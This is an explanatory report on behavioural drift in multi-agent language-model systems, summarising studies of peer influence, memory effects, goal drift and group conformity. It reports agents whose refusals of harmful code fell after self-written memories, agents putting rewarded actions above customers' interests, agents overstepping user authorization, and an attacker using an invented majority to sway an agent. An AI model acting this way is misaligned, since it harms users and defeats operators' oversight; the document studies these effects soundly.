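# Behavioural drift in multi-agent AI systems: how agents change under peer influence, incentives and scarcity

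## What behavioural drift is and how to tell it from a fixed disposition

Behavioural drift is a change in how an AI agent acts in the same situation, which builds up over a run and lasts after the pressure that caused it has gone. These agents are built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text by predicting what comes next. Companies and researchers now run such agents in groups, where they exchange messages, divide up tasks, trade and draw on common budgets, sometimes for weeks without a restart. Most safety tests look at one model at a time, in a fresh conversation that lasts minutes. If agents change around other agents, or simply as a run goes on, the results of these tests may not match how the agents later behave.

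Reports that an agent has changed are common but hard to interpret. Suppose an agent in a simulated town starts stealing on the sixth day. It may have learned to steal from its neighbours, run short of money, or filled its memory with its own notes. Or the model may steal at about that rate whenever it is in that situation, even on the first day. Telling these explanations apart requires a definition of the agent, a way to measure its behaviour, and something to compare that behaviour with.

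### What an agent consists of

In this report, an agent is a language model run in a loop with a role prompt, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. The role prompt is standing text that assigns the model a part (trader, mediator, engineer) and lists the rules. Memory is a store of text outside the model. Tools are programs that carry out the actions the model writes, such as sending a message or transferring credits. On each turn of the loop, software combines the role prompt, some stored memories, any new messages and the results of earlier actions into a single text, called the context. The model reads the context and writes its next action, which a tool then carries out.

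The model retains nothing between turns. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) describes models as inherently stateless, so long tasks depend on memory for continuity. Agents write much of that memory themselves. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes agents as combining a model with fixed weights and editable text that they maintain. In *Emergence World*, for instance, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in their simulated towns a log of events, a diary and a record of its relationships. An agent's behaviour can therefore change while the weights stay fixed, because on the tenth day the same model reads a different text, much of it written by the agent.

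### Behaviour as a probability

A language model usually picks its words by a weighted random draw, so the same context can lead to different actions on different attempts. A single action, such as one theft, is therefore weak evidence of how an agent tends to act. Observers can instead measure p(a | s, c), the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, given the rest of its context c. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, use nearly the same notation and write a change in behaviour as a move from p(a | x, ∅) to p(a | x, c), where x is the question and ∅ is an empty context. The first probability describes the model's base disposition, which is how it tends to act in a situation when tested alone with a fresh context, measured over repeated samples.

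Drift between two times is then the distance between two distributions over actions in the same test situation:

D = ½ Σₐ | p(a | s, c₂) − p(a | s, c₁) |

The sum runs over all available actions, and D lies between 0 (no change) and 1 (no overlap). With only two actions, to take the credits or leave them, D is the difference between two rates. An agent whose rate of taking the credits rises from 2% to 12% has a D of 0.10.

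Two finite samples from one unchanged distribution will nearly always differ a little, so D comes out above zero even when the agent hasn't changed. A measured distance therefore needs to be compared with the distance that an uninfluenced agent shows. Repeating a task can also reveal that what seemed to be a change was there from the start. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that overstep what their users have allowed, ran each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in roughly 83 to 86% of the runs on average. Behaviour that recurs this often from the same starting point looks more like a base disposition towards that task than like the drift named in the title.

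The test must also leave the run undisturbed, since a question put to a working agent becomes part of its context. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) solve this by copying the agent's context at a chosen moment, asking the test question only in the copy, then discarding it. The original session continues without the question in its context.

### The routes of change

Messages from peers are the most direct route to drift, because whatever another agent writes stays in the context until something removes it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) treat the receiving agent as a function f(C, O), where C is its own knowledge of the task and O is the peer's output. They define influence as the change in the probability of the agent's answer when O is present, and estimate it by repeating each round ten times for every text.

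Memories that an agent writes and later rereads can also change its behaviour, even when no other agent is involved. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B complete three rounds of programming tasks and distil strategies from them. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. Adding the strategies reduced its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%, with no change to the model's weights.

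In a second experiment, the same group planted records of past successes and failures in the memories of seven models, then posed a new case in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put whatever had earned good feedback before ahead of the interests of the customer or the firm in more than 60% of cases. With no memory, the unsafe rate was zero. Because the records were handmade, the figure is limited evidence about ordinary use, but the researchers also let one service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds. Its conduct stayed steady until about round 60 and then collapsed. Judging by the logs, the collapse stemmed from a single event, in which the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it.

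Rewriting memory can also do harm, although many designs have the agent revise its notes after every interaction on the assumption that it cannot. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* reports that agents often benefit from single past episodes but do not reliably turn them into stable general lessons. The comparison of agents with and without memory has also spread beyond research papers of this kind. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses it to count unsafe responses across several domains.

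A change in resources changes the agent's situation, s. An agent with two credits left may hoard them when an agent with two hundred would not, and this difference is not a sign of drift. It would be a sign of drift if the agent kept hoarding after its credits came back.

A group can also change while every member stays as it was. Take ten agents, eight of which steal in 1% of trials and two in 30%. (These numbers are invented.) The group's average is 6.8%. Remove the two thieves and it drops to 1%; copy each of them once instead and it climbs to about 10.7%. In general, if agent i makes up a share wᵢ of the group and acts in a given way with probability pᵢ, and a prime marks the later value, the change in the group's average P is

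ΔP = Σ (w′ᵢ − wᵢ) pᵢ + Σ w′ᵢ (p′ᵢ − pᵢ)

The left-hand sum comes from removing and copying agents, and the right-hand sum comes from change inside agents, which is the only part that counts as drift. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that nobody can reliably infer collective behaviour from single agents alone. The formula shows that inferring change in individual agents from collective behaviour is risky too, since a town that grows more peaceful may only have lost its violent residents.

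Finally, retraining changes an agent's weights. Shao and colleagues followed models that invent coding problems, try to solve them and train on the results. They tested safety every ten steps over 200 training steps, and the share of safe answers to harmful requests tended to fall, although the method was not designed to lower it. A computer-use agent that had trained on tasks built around its own failures stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. When the researchers gave one of the self-trained coding models a further round of safety training, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

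### Is drift only a disposition revealed?

An obvious objection to most of this is that if the weights are fixed, the model is the same function throughout the run. It returns different distributions for the contexts of day one and day ten, but both were settled when training ended. On this view, nothing has drifted. The model would always have behaved this way in such a context, and a sufficiently thorough tester could have found that out before the run.

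Much of this is right, and one experiment comes close to demonstrating it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents on a simulated trading desk the goal of maximising profit, while stakeholders repeatedly sent messages urging lower emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave the newer models a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. So the susceptible models already had the disposition, and the inherited transcript brought it out.

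But 30 steps of pressure had not brought it out. A model has far too many possible contexts to test, and which of them arise depends on what the agent has done, what it has written down and whom it has met. The operator has to deal with an agent, which is the model together with its accumulated text, and the agent can change even though the model's function does not. The operator needs to know how long a change lasts and what would undo it, and both can be tested.

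The test needs four rates for the same action. The first, r₀, is the rate with a fresh context before the run, and r₁ is the rate under pressure, for instance while credits are scarce. The third, r₂, is the rate after the original situation is restored with the memory left in place, and r₃ is the rate after the memory has also been cleared.

- r₁ − r₂ is the situational response, which disappears as soon as the situation returns to what it was.
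- r₂ − r₃ is drift held in memory, which lasts until someone clears the memory.
- r₃ − r₀ is a change in the weights, which survives clearing.

The three parts add up to the total change, r₁ − r₀. If nobody has retrained the model, the last part should be zero apart from sampling noise. A difference larger than that noise would suggest that the clearing was incomplete or that the provider had switched to a new version of the model.

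Clearing has to cover any tools and working procedures an agent has stored, as well as its notes. It also has to cover other agents' memories, because if the neighbours still remember a theft and treat the thief accordingly, the situation has not gone back to what it was. Shortening the context is not enough either. Coding agents regularly compact long sessions, replacing the older part with a summary. Ding and colleagues examined 169 compactions and found an average change of −0.03 in their drift measure, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. They count this as no effect in either direction.

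Menon and colleagues also report a case in which behaviour persisted after its cause was removed. They had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to ask for minimum emissions. This removed the instruction to seek profit from the context but left the record of the agent's own profitable trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting mostly switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

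### Agents that drift alone

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) defined goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its assigned objective over time. They measured it in a simulation where each trading agent worked alone, so the results are hard to use as evidence for claims about peer influence. Their score compares two runs. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into goal-aligned stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. With a prompt that simply stated the goal of profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models. A more emphatic prompt lowered them significantly, and the best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Pairs of runs in which the pressured agent does better count as zero, so chance differences can only raise the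 average score. Menon and colleagues' near-zero results for newer models show that scores of this size are specific to models from 2024.

Models can also drift without pressure. Ding and colleagues used long records of real programming sessions, one with 9,643 agent steps, and then asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Assistants tend to disclaim preferences in a fresh chat, but after the coding session many named one. A second model scored each reply from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The control replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. Of the 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler. In an extension from September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and near zero for GPT-6, with Claude Fable 5.1 in between.

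It is unclear how much of this is drift. Drift in the strict sense builds up over time, but this shift was present at the first checkpoint and declined mildly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a comparable effect, which suggests that the models were reacting to working transcripts in general and that the events of any particular session mattered little. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all models measured. The size of the effect also varies with the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165, but five judges disagreed even on its sign, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. Measures that use no judge, such as counts of hedging phrases and reply length, are firmer evidence. In the 23-model comparison, every model was continuing a transcript that Claude had produced, so the study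 does not show how far each would move after a long session of its own.

An agent's behaviour can still change measurably when it has no peers. A study that tests agents before and after they spend time in a group will include this change in its estimate of the group's effect unless it has a control group of agents without peers.

### The matched agent

The remedy is to compare the agent with a matched one that has the same model, role prompt, tools and starting resources, and runs for the same length of time, but alone. Suppose an agent takes another's credits in 2% of test trials at the start and in 12% after ten days among peers, while its matched twin reaches 7% after ten days alone. Five of the ten percentage points of change appeared without peers, so the other five are due to peers. A report that gave only the first two figures would show a sixfold rise among peers, but the relevant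 comparison for measuring their effect is 12% against 7%.

With 100 test trials per agent, the five-point difference has a standard error of about four points and could easily be chance. With 1,000 trials, the standard error falls to about 1.3 points. Even then, each agent's trials all come from one ten-day history, and another ten days might have gone differently, so the experimenter also needs several runs of each kind.

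Company can also change an agent without persuading it. Peers may have robbed the agent and left it short of credits, or they may just have filled its context with text. To separate these effects from persuasion, an experimenter can top up the agent's credits before the test, or have the solitary twin read and produce as much text as the sociable one. Without such matching, comparisons can mislead even within a single paper. Geng and colleagues report a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated positions after ten rounds of debate with another model, and 13.5% after solitary reading. The debates concerned moral dilemmas and safety requests while the reading concerned politics, so the difference between the two figures mixes the effect of company with the effect of the subject.

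*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) reports a real comparison of this kind. The researchers made identical copies of one model and varied only whether the copies interacted. After 30 rounds, the agents answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the discussion. The interacting copies' answers had shifted by about 0.92 on a scale built from absolute differences, a conventionally large standardised effect of around 1.0. Copies that generated a matched amount of text alone showed part of this shift, but interaction produced the largest shift in both scenarios tested. The study measured questionnaire answers rather than theft, but like the invented example, it separates the change that occurs when agents work alone from the change that interaction adds.

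According to the same study, agents that have talked to each other are no longer statistically independent, so an interacting population counts as one observation, however many agents it contains. For example, ten agents that spend ten days together in one simulated town give a sample size of one.

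## Two agents disagree: how one exchange changes an answer

The simplest way for one agent to change another is a single exchange about a question they disagree on. Laustsen and colleagues measured the effect of such an exchange in isolation. Two agents independently label the same text and briefly explain their labels. Where the labels differ, one agent (the judge) reads its own label and explanation alongside those of the other (the peer), then labels the text again. The two then swap roles, so every pair of models gives a result in each direction.

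The seven models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They are the small and large versions of Google's Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion weights), Meta's Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), plus OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The 238,682 texts cover three tasks: detecting sarcasm, classifying sentiment as positive or negative, and answering yes-or-no commonsense questions. The researchers treat sentiment as the easiest task and sarcasm as the hardest.

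### How the scores work

Because a wavering model often changes its label with no peer present, Laustsen and colleagues score the change in probability described earlier, estimated from ten runs of each round. If y is the peer's label, the shift is

Δ = p(y after reading the peer) − p(y alone)

Suppose a judge working alone calls a remark sarcastic in two trials out of ten, while the peer always calls it sarcastic. The researchers take the judge's "literal" answers, repeat some of them to make ten, and pair each with one of the peer's answers. If the judge now says "sarcastic" eight times, the shift is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The largest possible shift is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75. Positive shifts make up the influence score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the judge had said "sarcastic" only once, the shift would have been −0.1. Negative shifts go into a separate backfiring score,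 which records how far the judge moved away from the peer's answer.

The researchers correct separately for agents' bias towards one label. Gemma 27B calls 91.6% of the remarks sarcastic in all ten trials, although only about half of them are, so when it disagrees with another agent, it is nearly always the one that answers "sarcastic". The researchers sort the texts by whether each agent always gives one label, always gives the other or gives both, then score each group separately and average the groups with equal weight. This stops the most common kind of disagreement from dominating the score, but the score is therefore not the rate at which an agent would change its answer in ordinary use. In the test of GPT-OSS 20B's influence on Llama 70B's sarcasm labels, one group of 267 texts scored 0.90 and another of 7,000 scored 0.11, and both counted equally.

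Keeping positive and negative shifts apart also stops chance movements from cancelling out. A judge that splits five to five on a text will show an average shift of about 0.09 in each direction even if its underlying tendency doesn't change, because ten trials are few. This hardly matters for five of the seven models, which give the same label in all ten trials on more than 90% of texts. But GPT-OSS 20B gives mixed labels on 58% of the sarcasm items, and Llama 8B does so on about 43% of the commonsense questions.

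### Who moves whom

Most influence scores were above 0.5, and many exceeded 0.75. A judge's susceptibility is its average score across its peers, and a peer's persuasiveness is its average score across its judges. Across models and tasks, susceptibility had a standard deviation of 0.19 and persuasiveness 0.10, so influence depended more on the judge than on the peer. Gemma 27B was the most susceptible judge on every task (0.78 to 0.89), yet it was also an effective persuader. GPT-OSS 20B was persuasive too, but its susceptibility on sarcasm was only 0.28.

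Giving the same answer every time did not protect a model from peer influence. The paper's text puts Gemma 27B's consistency on sarcasm at 99.95%, although its table of label shares adds up to 97.9%. Both figures are very high, yet the model's susceptibility on that task was 0.89. The two can occur together because a model that labels nearly every remark sarcastic is consistent even if it is poor at telling sarcastic remarks from sincere ones. Across judges and tasks, consistency even rose with susceptibility (a rank correlation of 0.61), but four large models and three tasks are thin evidence for a general rule.

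Backfiring occurred in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on commonsense and 7% on sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs. The paper's own figures do not support its conclusion that harder tasks produce larger shifts. Across the four large judges in mixed pairs, influence averaged 0.49 on sarcasm, 0.58 on commonsense and 0.67 on sentiment.

When the two agents ran on different models, the larger model had no systematic advantage in changing the other's answer. Small Gemma and Llama models swayed larger models in their families about as much as the larger models swayed them, or more, while the small Qwen model had little effect on the large one. However, smaller peers provoked stronger backfiring.

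According to the paper, GPT-OSS 20B was 17 to 79% less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, but Llama 70B was 13 to 27% more susceptible. These comparisons aren't quite like for like, because two copies of one model can disagree only on texts that the model labels both ways, while the mixed-pair scores also include texts that the judge always labelled the same way. The paper's detailed results allow a fairer comparison, restricted to texts that both agents labelled both ways. The last column of the table averages the scores against the three other large models.

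| Judge | Task | Same model | Mixed pairs, all texts | Mixed pairs, wavering texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | Sarcasm | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Commonsense | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Sentiment | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | Sarcasm | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 70B | Commonsense | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B | Sentiment | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Llama is still more open to other models on all three tasks under the restriction, though one of the commonsense scores is based on only 30 texts. GPT-OSS 20B still shows a large gap only on sarcasm.

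### What in the message does the work

The agents' explanations account for part of this. On sarcasm, GPT-OSS 20B wrote 23 words on average and argued for its label, while Llama 70B wrote seven and often just stated its label. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two agents' answers in the prompt, so that each judge saw its own reasoning presented as the peer's. GPT-OSS 20B's influence score as judge rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and Llama's fell from 0.58 to 0.43. Both models gave more weight to what GPT-OSS 20B had written, whichever agent the prompt credited with it.

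Whether the judge can see its own earlier answer can matter even more. When the researchers removed that answer from the prompt, Llama's influence on Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76, although Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model for the latitudes of cities, then told it that another model disagreed. It changed its answer in 39.2% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 85.0% when it was hidden.

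Some of the movement may not be caused by the peer, since Laustsen and colleagues did not test whether the judge changes its answer when asked to reconsider without seeing a peer's answer. When the peer agreed with the judge, the large models barely changed their answers. Llama 8B did change on the sarcasm task. On the few texts to which it had always given the negative label, it moved away from that label by 0.83 on average after Llama 70B agreed with it. Its sarcasm scores therefore partly reflect the wording of the second prompt.

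In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control with five copies of GPT-4o. On questions where the copies disagreed, 37% of answers changed when an agent reconsidered alone. The wording of the request mattered. In a separate test, an instruction to reconsider changed 16.7% of answers, against 8.8% for a neutral request to answer again. The rate also varied by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

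### Is yielding an error?

A peer's answer is evidence, and an agent that ignored it would throw information away. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in one of two labels, and a peer that is right 70% of the time picks the other. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule puts the judge's first label at

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The judge should keep its label but with less confidence. If it had started at 60%, its confidence would have fallen to 39% and it should switch. In a two-way choice, yielding is correct whenever the peer's reliability exceeds the judge's confidence. Models that share training data probably also share mistakes, which makes a peer's agreement or disagreement weaker evidence than this calculation assumes.

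Kumaran and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B against this standard by stating the other model's accuracy in the prompt. When Gemma's own first answer was hidden from it, it lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule required after opposing advice, but responded almost correctly to advice that agreed. Lowering confidence too much is an error even when the new answer is right.

Laustsen and colleagues set out to measure influence, and report correctness only as a change in F1, a score that combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Scores improved most on sarcasm and generally fell on sentiment. This would make sense if a peer helps a judge that knows little and distracts one that was doing well. Pairs of different models also did better than pairs of the same model, and small judges gained more from large peers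 than large judges did from small ones.

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts good and bad changes more directly. The researchers gave the receiving agent its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database schema, and compared its answers when a peer's message was hidden, shown, or rewritten to reverse its conclusion. Among 2,667 items that the receivers could solve alone, the message led to a wrong answer in 297, or 11.1%, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of model and task. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers checked, the new answer was the peer's specific mistake. Receivers lost far fewer correct answers when they tried again without the message. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 2 this way and 17 with the message.

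But hiding all messages would be a poor remedy, because removing the peer's message when the peer was right lowered the receivers' accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points.

How often a wrong peer changes an agent's answer seems to depend on whether the agent can check that answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. One wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct answers on a broad multiple-choice exam, 36.5% on hard science questions and 42.5% on obscure facts. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, perhaps more than half on the science questions, and giving up a guess doesn't mean losing knowledge. Against several wrong peers, more accurate models yielded less, while model size made no difference.

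Hussain and Nielbo also tried to make models hold to their answers more firmly when faced with a group of peers that all agreed. The strongest instruction from earlier research raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 points on the broad exam, but cut the share of correct advice they accepted by 15.3 points. Having the model work through the question first raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, though only in subjects such as mathematics and physics where it could derive the answer. Deriving the answer helps a model tell right peers from wrong ones, while an instruction to stand firm makes it resist both.

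Even the overall balance of good and bad changes is unsettled. Hao and colleagues looked at cases where an agent kept its answer after reconsidering it alone, then switched to a peer's. Of these switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a much worse balance, but they tested small, older models against six scripted peers that gave no reasons.

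### After the exchange

Laustsen and colleagues tested compressed versions of models with at most 72 billion weights, and they caution that their results may not apply to large commercial models. Gong and colleagues included newer receivers, among them GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, and all of them sometimes gave up correct answers. Neither experiment gave the judge a stake in the outcome. It lost no credits and harmed no other agent by choosing a wrong label, so the scores are weak evidence about whether a peer could persuade an agent, for example, to steal or to break a rule it had been following.

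The scores also do not measure drift, because the experiment ends while the peer's message is still in the judge's context and so does not test whether the change persists without it. The judge might well keep its revised answer after the message is removed, since Gemma 3 12B held strongly to its earlier answer when that answer was visible. But when Kumaran and colleagues planted a wrong answer to a trivial question (which of two numbers is even), the model abandoned it in 74.5% of cases. An adopted mistake may therefore last longest when the agent cannot easily check it.

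A judge that gives in may also keep some trace of its first view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked inside four models for a signal of the premise an agent had held before it gave in to a majority. In Llama, which gave in 90% of the time, the signal was 6% as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them. In Qwen3.6-27B, which gave in 39% of the time, it was 45% as strong. Changing one setting of the analysis raised these figures to 34% and 109%, and the paper presents the comparison as an observation rather than a finding. In both models, mentioning an alternative weakened the signal about as much as giving in did.

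## Fifty agents and a majority: conformity against a model's own bias

An agent in a group may see dozens of opinions at once, and every agent that adopts the majority's opinion enlarges the majority that the next one sees. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback with nearly everything else removed. Fifty agents running on the same model each hold one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". Software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The reply becomes that agent's opinion, and the software picks again.

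The agents don't exchange arguments and have no memory, including of the opinion they held a moment earlier. The names on the list are random strings that change at every step, so no agent can build a reputation, and the prompt contains no request or reward for agreement. The researchers tested nine models on 100 opinion pairs. Most were political, and a few were harmless, such as cats versus dogs.

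The state of a group is a single number, the balance of opinion

m = (N_A − N_B) / N

where N_A and N_B count the agents on each side and N is the size of the group. An even split gives m = 0, and a group with 5 agents for A and 45 for B has m = −0.8.

In the main example, the model is Google's Gemma 3 27B, A is "gender self-identification" and B is "biological sex classification". The researchers ran the group 25 times from each of seven starting balances. From an even split, the group always moved to A. From m = −0.4, some runs ended at A and others at B, but from m = −0.8, virtually every run ended at B.

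### Separating the majority's pull from the model's bias

To explain this, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often a single agent chooses A at each balance of opinion. For almost every model and pair, one curve fitted the results well:

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through the origin, so P rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when m = −h. The parameter h is the model's own bias, measured as the opposing majority that would cancel it. An agent with h = 0.1 is undecided when 45% of the group holds A, and one with h = 0.4 is undecided when only 30% does. The parameter β sets how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0 the agent chooses A half the time, whatever the others think, and at high β a modest majority determines nearly every answer.

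A single observation cannot separate conformity from bias, because an agent that picks A when most of the others hold A may be following them or may prefer A anyway. But the pull of the majority reverses when the group leans the other way, while the bias stays the same. Under the fitted law, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A is 2βm + 2βh, where the first term is the pull of the majority and the second is the bias. If an experimenter shows an agent a majority for A and then an equally large majority for B, adding the two log-odds leaves only the bias term, and subtracting them leaves only the majority term.

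So h corresponds to base disposition and β to peer influence, although the bias h also depends on the list of peers shown to the agents when they answer. When the researchers varied the group from 20 to 500 agents, h tended to shrink as the list grew, while β stayed level or rose slightly.

### When a group stays stuck

If agents choose A with probability P(m), the average opinion among agents that have just answered is 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group comes to rest where this matches the balance it already has:

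m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose the model favours A, so that h is positive. When h is small and β is large enough, the S-shaped curve on the right crosses the straight line on the left three times. The outer crossings are stable points, one with a large majority for A and one with a large majority for B. The middle crossing is the tipping point between them. Raising h slides the curve sideways until the tipping point meets the stable point for B and both vanish, after which every group returns to A.

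At the moment they meet, the curve only touches the line, so the two have the same slope:

β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]) = 1

Because tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at a resting point, this becomes β(1 − m²) = 1, and on the B side m = −√(1 − 1/β). Solving the resting equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting the value of m into it yields the largest bias at which a group can still be stuck:

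h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β)) / β

A group can keep a majority that opposes its own bias if β is above 1 and |h| is below h_c. For β = 2, √(1 − 1/β) is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881. Dividing 0.881 by β gives 0.441, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

The table shows two invented groups with β = 2. Both start with 45 of 50 agents for B. At each step, the new balance is tanh[β(m + h)], where m is the current balance.

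| Step | h = 0.1 | h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.66 |
| 2 | −0.92 | −0.48 |
| 3 | −0.93 | −0.17 |
| 4 | −0.93 | 0.44 |
| 5 | −0.93 | 0.93 |
| 6 | −0.93 | 0.99 |

The group with the weaker bias settles with about 48 of its 50 agents on side B, which each would reject if the list were evenly split. Its tipping point is near m = −0.20, so B must start with about 30 of the 50 agents for this to happen. The group with the stronger bias recovers from the same position, but it would not recover if the pull were increased to β = 3, because h_c would rise to about 0.43.

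The calculation updates all agents together and leaves out chance. In reality, a chance run of answers could eventually push a stuck group of 50 past its tipping point, so De Marzo and colleagues call the stuck state metastable (long-lived but not permanent). They took the mathematics from the Curie–Weiss model of magnetism, in which atoms tend to line up with one another and with an outside field.

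### How many opinions can get stuck

A group can get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. Gemini here means Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and ChatGPT means GPT-5 mini with reasoning at its minimum. Both are small, cheap models, so these results provide little evidence about the companies' strongest systems or about models that reason before they answer.

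The boundary also predicted how groups behaved. For each of the nine models, the researchers picked 20 pairs at random and started ten runs with 95% of the agents on the side the model disfavours. Groups mostly stayed on that side when the pair was below the boundary, and they returned to the favoured side when it was above.

Some groups never get stuck. Gemma agents returned to "renewable energy" even when nearly all of them started at "fossil fuels", because the model's bias on that pair is too strong. Agents built on Llama 3.1 8B always recovered on the gender pair where Gemma agents got stuck. In general, the smaller models followed the majority less closely and had fewer pairs in the stuck region.

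The pairs most likely to get stuck are those with h close to zero, so the 60% includes questions on which the model had hardly any preference for the majority to override. The shares were also measured with only one prompt. Across five wordings of the request, the curve kept its shape, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that aligning individual models guarantees nothing about a population of them. This is true if the individual models are tested without seeing any peers. But the agents in their study have no memory and see only the list, so one agent's curve P(m) determines the group's behaviour, apart from chance. A tester could show a single agent invented lists, fit β and h, and predict the stuck state without running a group. De Marzo and colleagues also note that an attacker could use an invented majority to sway a lone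 agent.

### A group that remembers what its members cannot

The same equations predict what happens when outsiders join a group temporarily. De Marzo and colleagues added agents that always supported B to a group of 50 Gemma agents, then removed them. On the gender pair, the group moved to B and stayed there after the outsiders left. On a pair contrasting renewable and non-renewable energy, it returned to its original opinion.

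It took 35 fixed agents alongside the 50 ordinary ones to produce the lasting shift in this demonstration, and the group that recovered had faced 225. These numbers are large, but 35 out of 85 is still a minority. A minority can tip a group because a few ordinary agents choose B by chance at every stage, and each one lowers A's share of the list. In the invented group with β = 2 and h = 0.1, 15 fixed agents would be enough by the same equations. Each ordinary agent would choose B only about 7% of the time at first, but each switch to B would make further switches more likely. The researchers report that for some pairs fewer than 10% suffice.

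They also changed the number of fixed agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same number of fixed agents present, the group held different opinions depending on which side had been strong before, an effect physicists call hysteresis. Part of the difference may have arisen because the group had only 50 updates to settle at each level. If an update means one agent's turn, as in the main experiment, more than a third of the agents would not have been asked at all at a given level. With so few updates, even a group that always recovers eventually would lag behind. The injection experiment is better evidence because the shift there outlasted its cause.

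No agent in the tipped group has any memory of the past. The shift persists because each agent reads the opinions currently on display and then helps to renew them. Clearing an agent's context, the usual remedy for drift held in memory, would therefore do nothing. An agent taken out of the group and shown an evenly split list would choose A as often as it did before the outsiders came. Each agent still responds to its situation as it did before, and only the group has changed, so this isn't drift in the strict sense. To undo the shift, an operator would have to change what the agents see of one another.

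### What "misalignment" means here

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when interaction among its members leads it away from the opinion it would normally settle on, which they find by starting the group from an even split. Safety research usually uses the term for a system that acts against human values or its operator's intentions. Under the paper's definition, agents that stay on pasta are misaligned if an evenly divided group would have ended up at pizza. A group would also be misaligned if its model had a harmful bias and a majority kept the agents on the harmless opinion.

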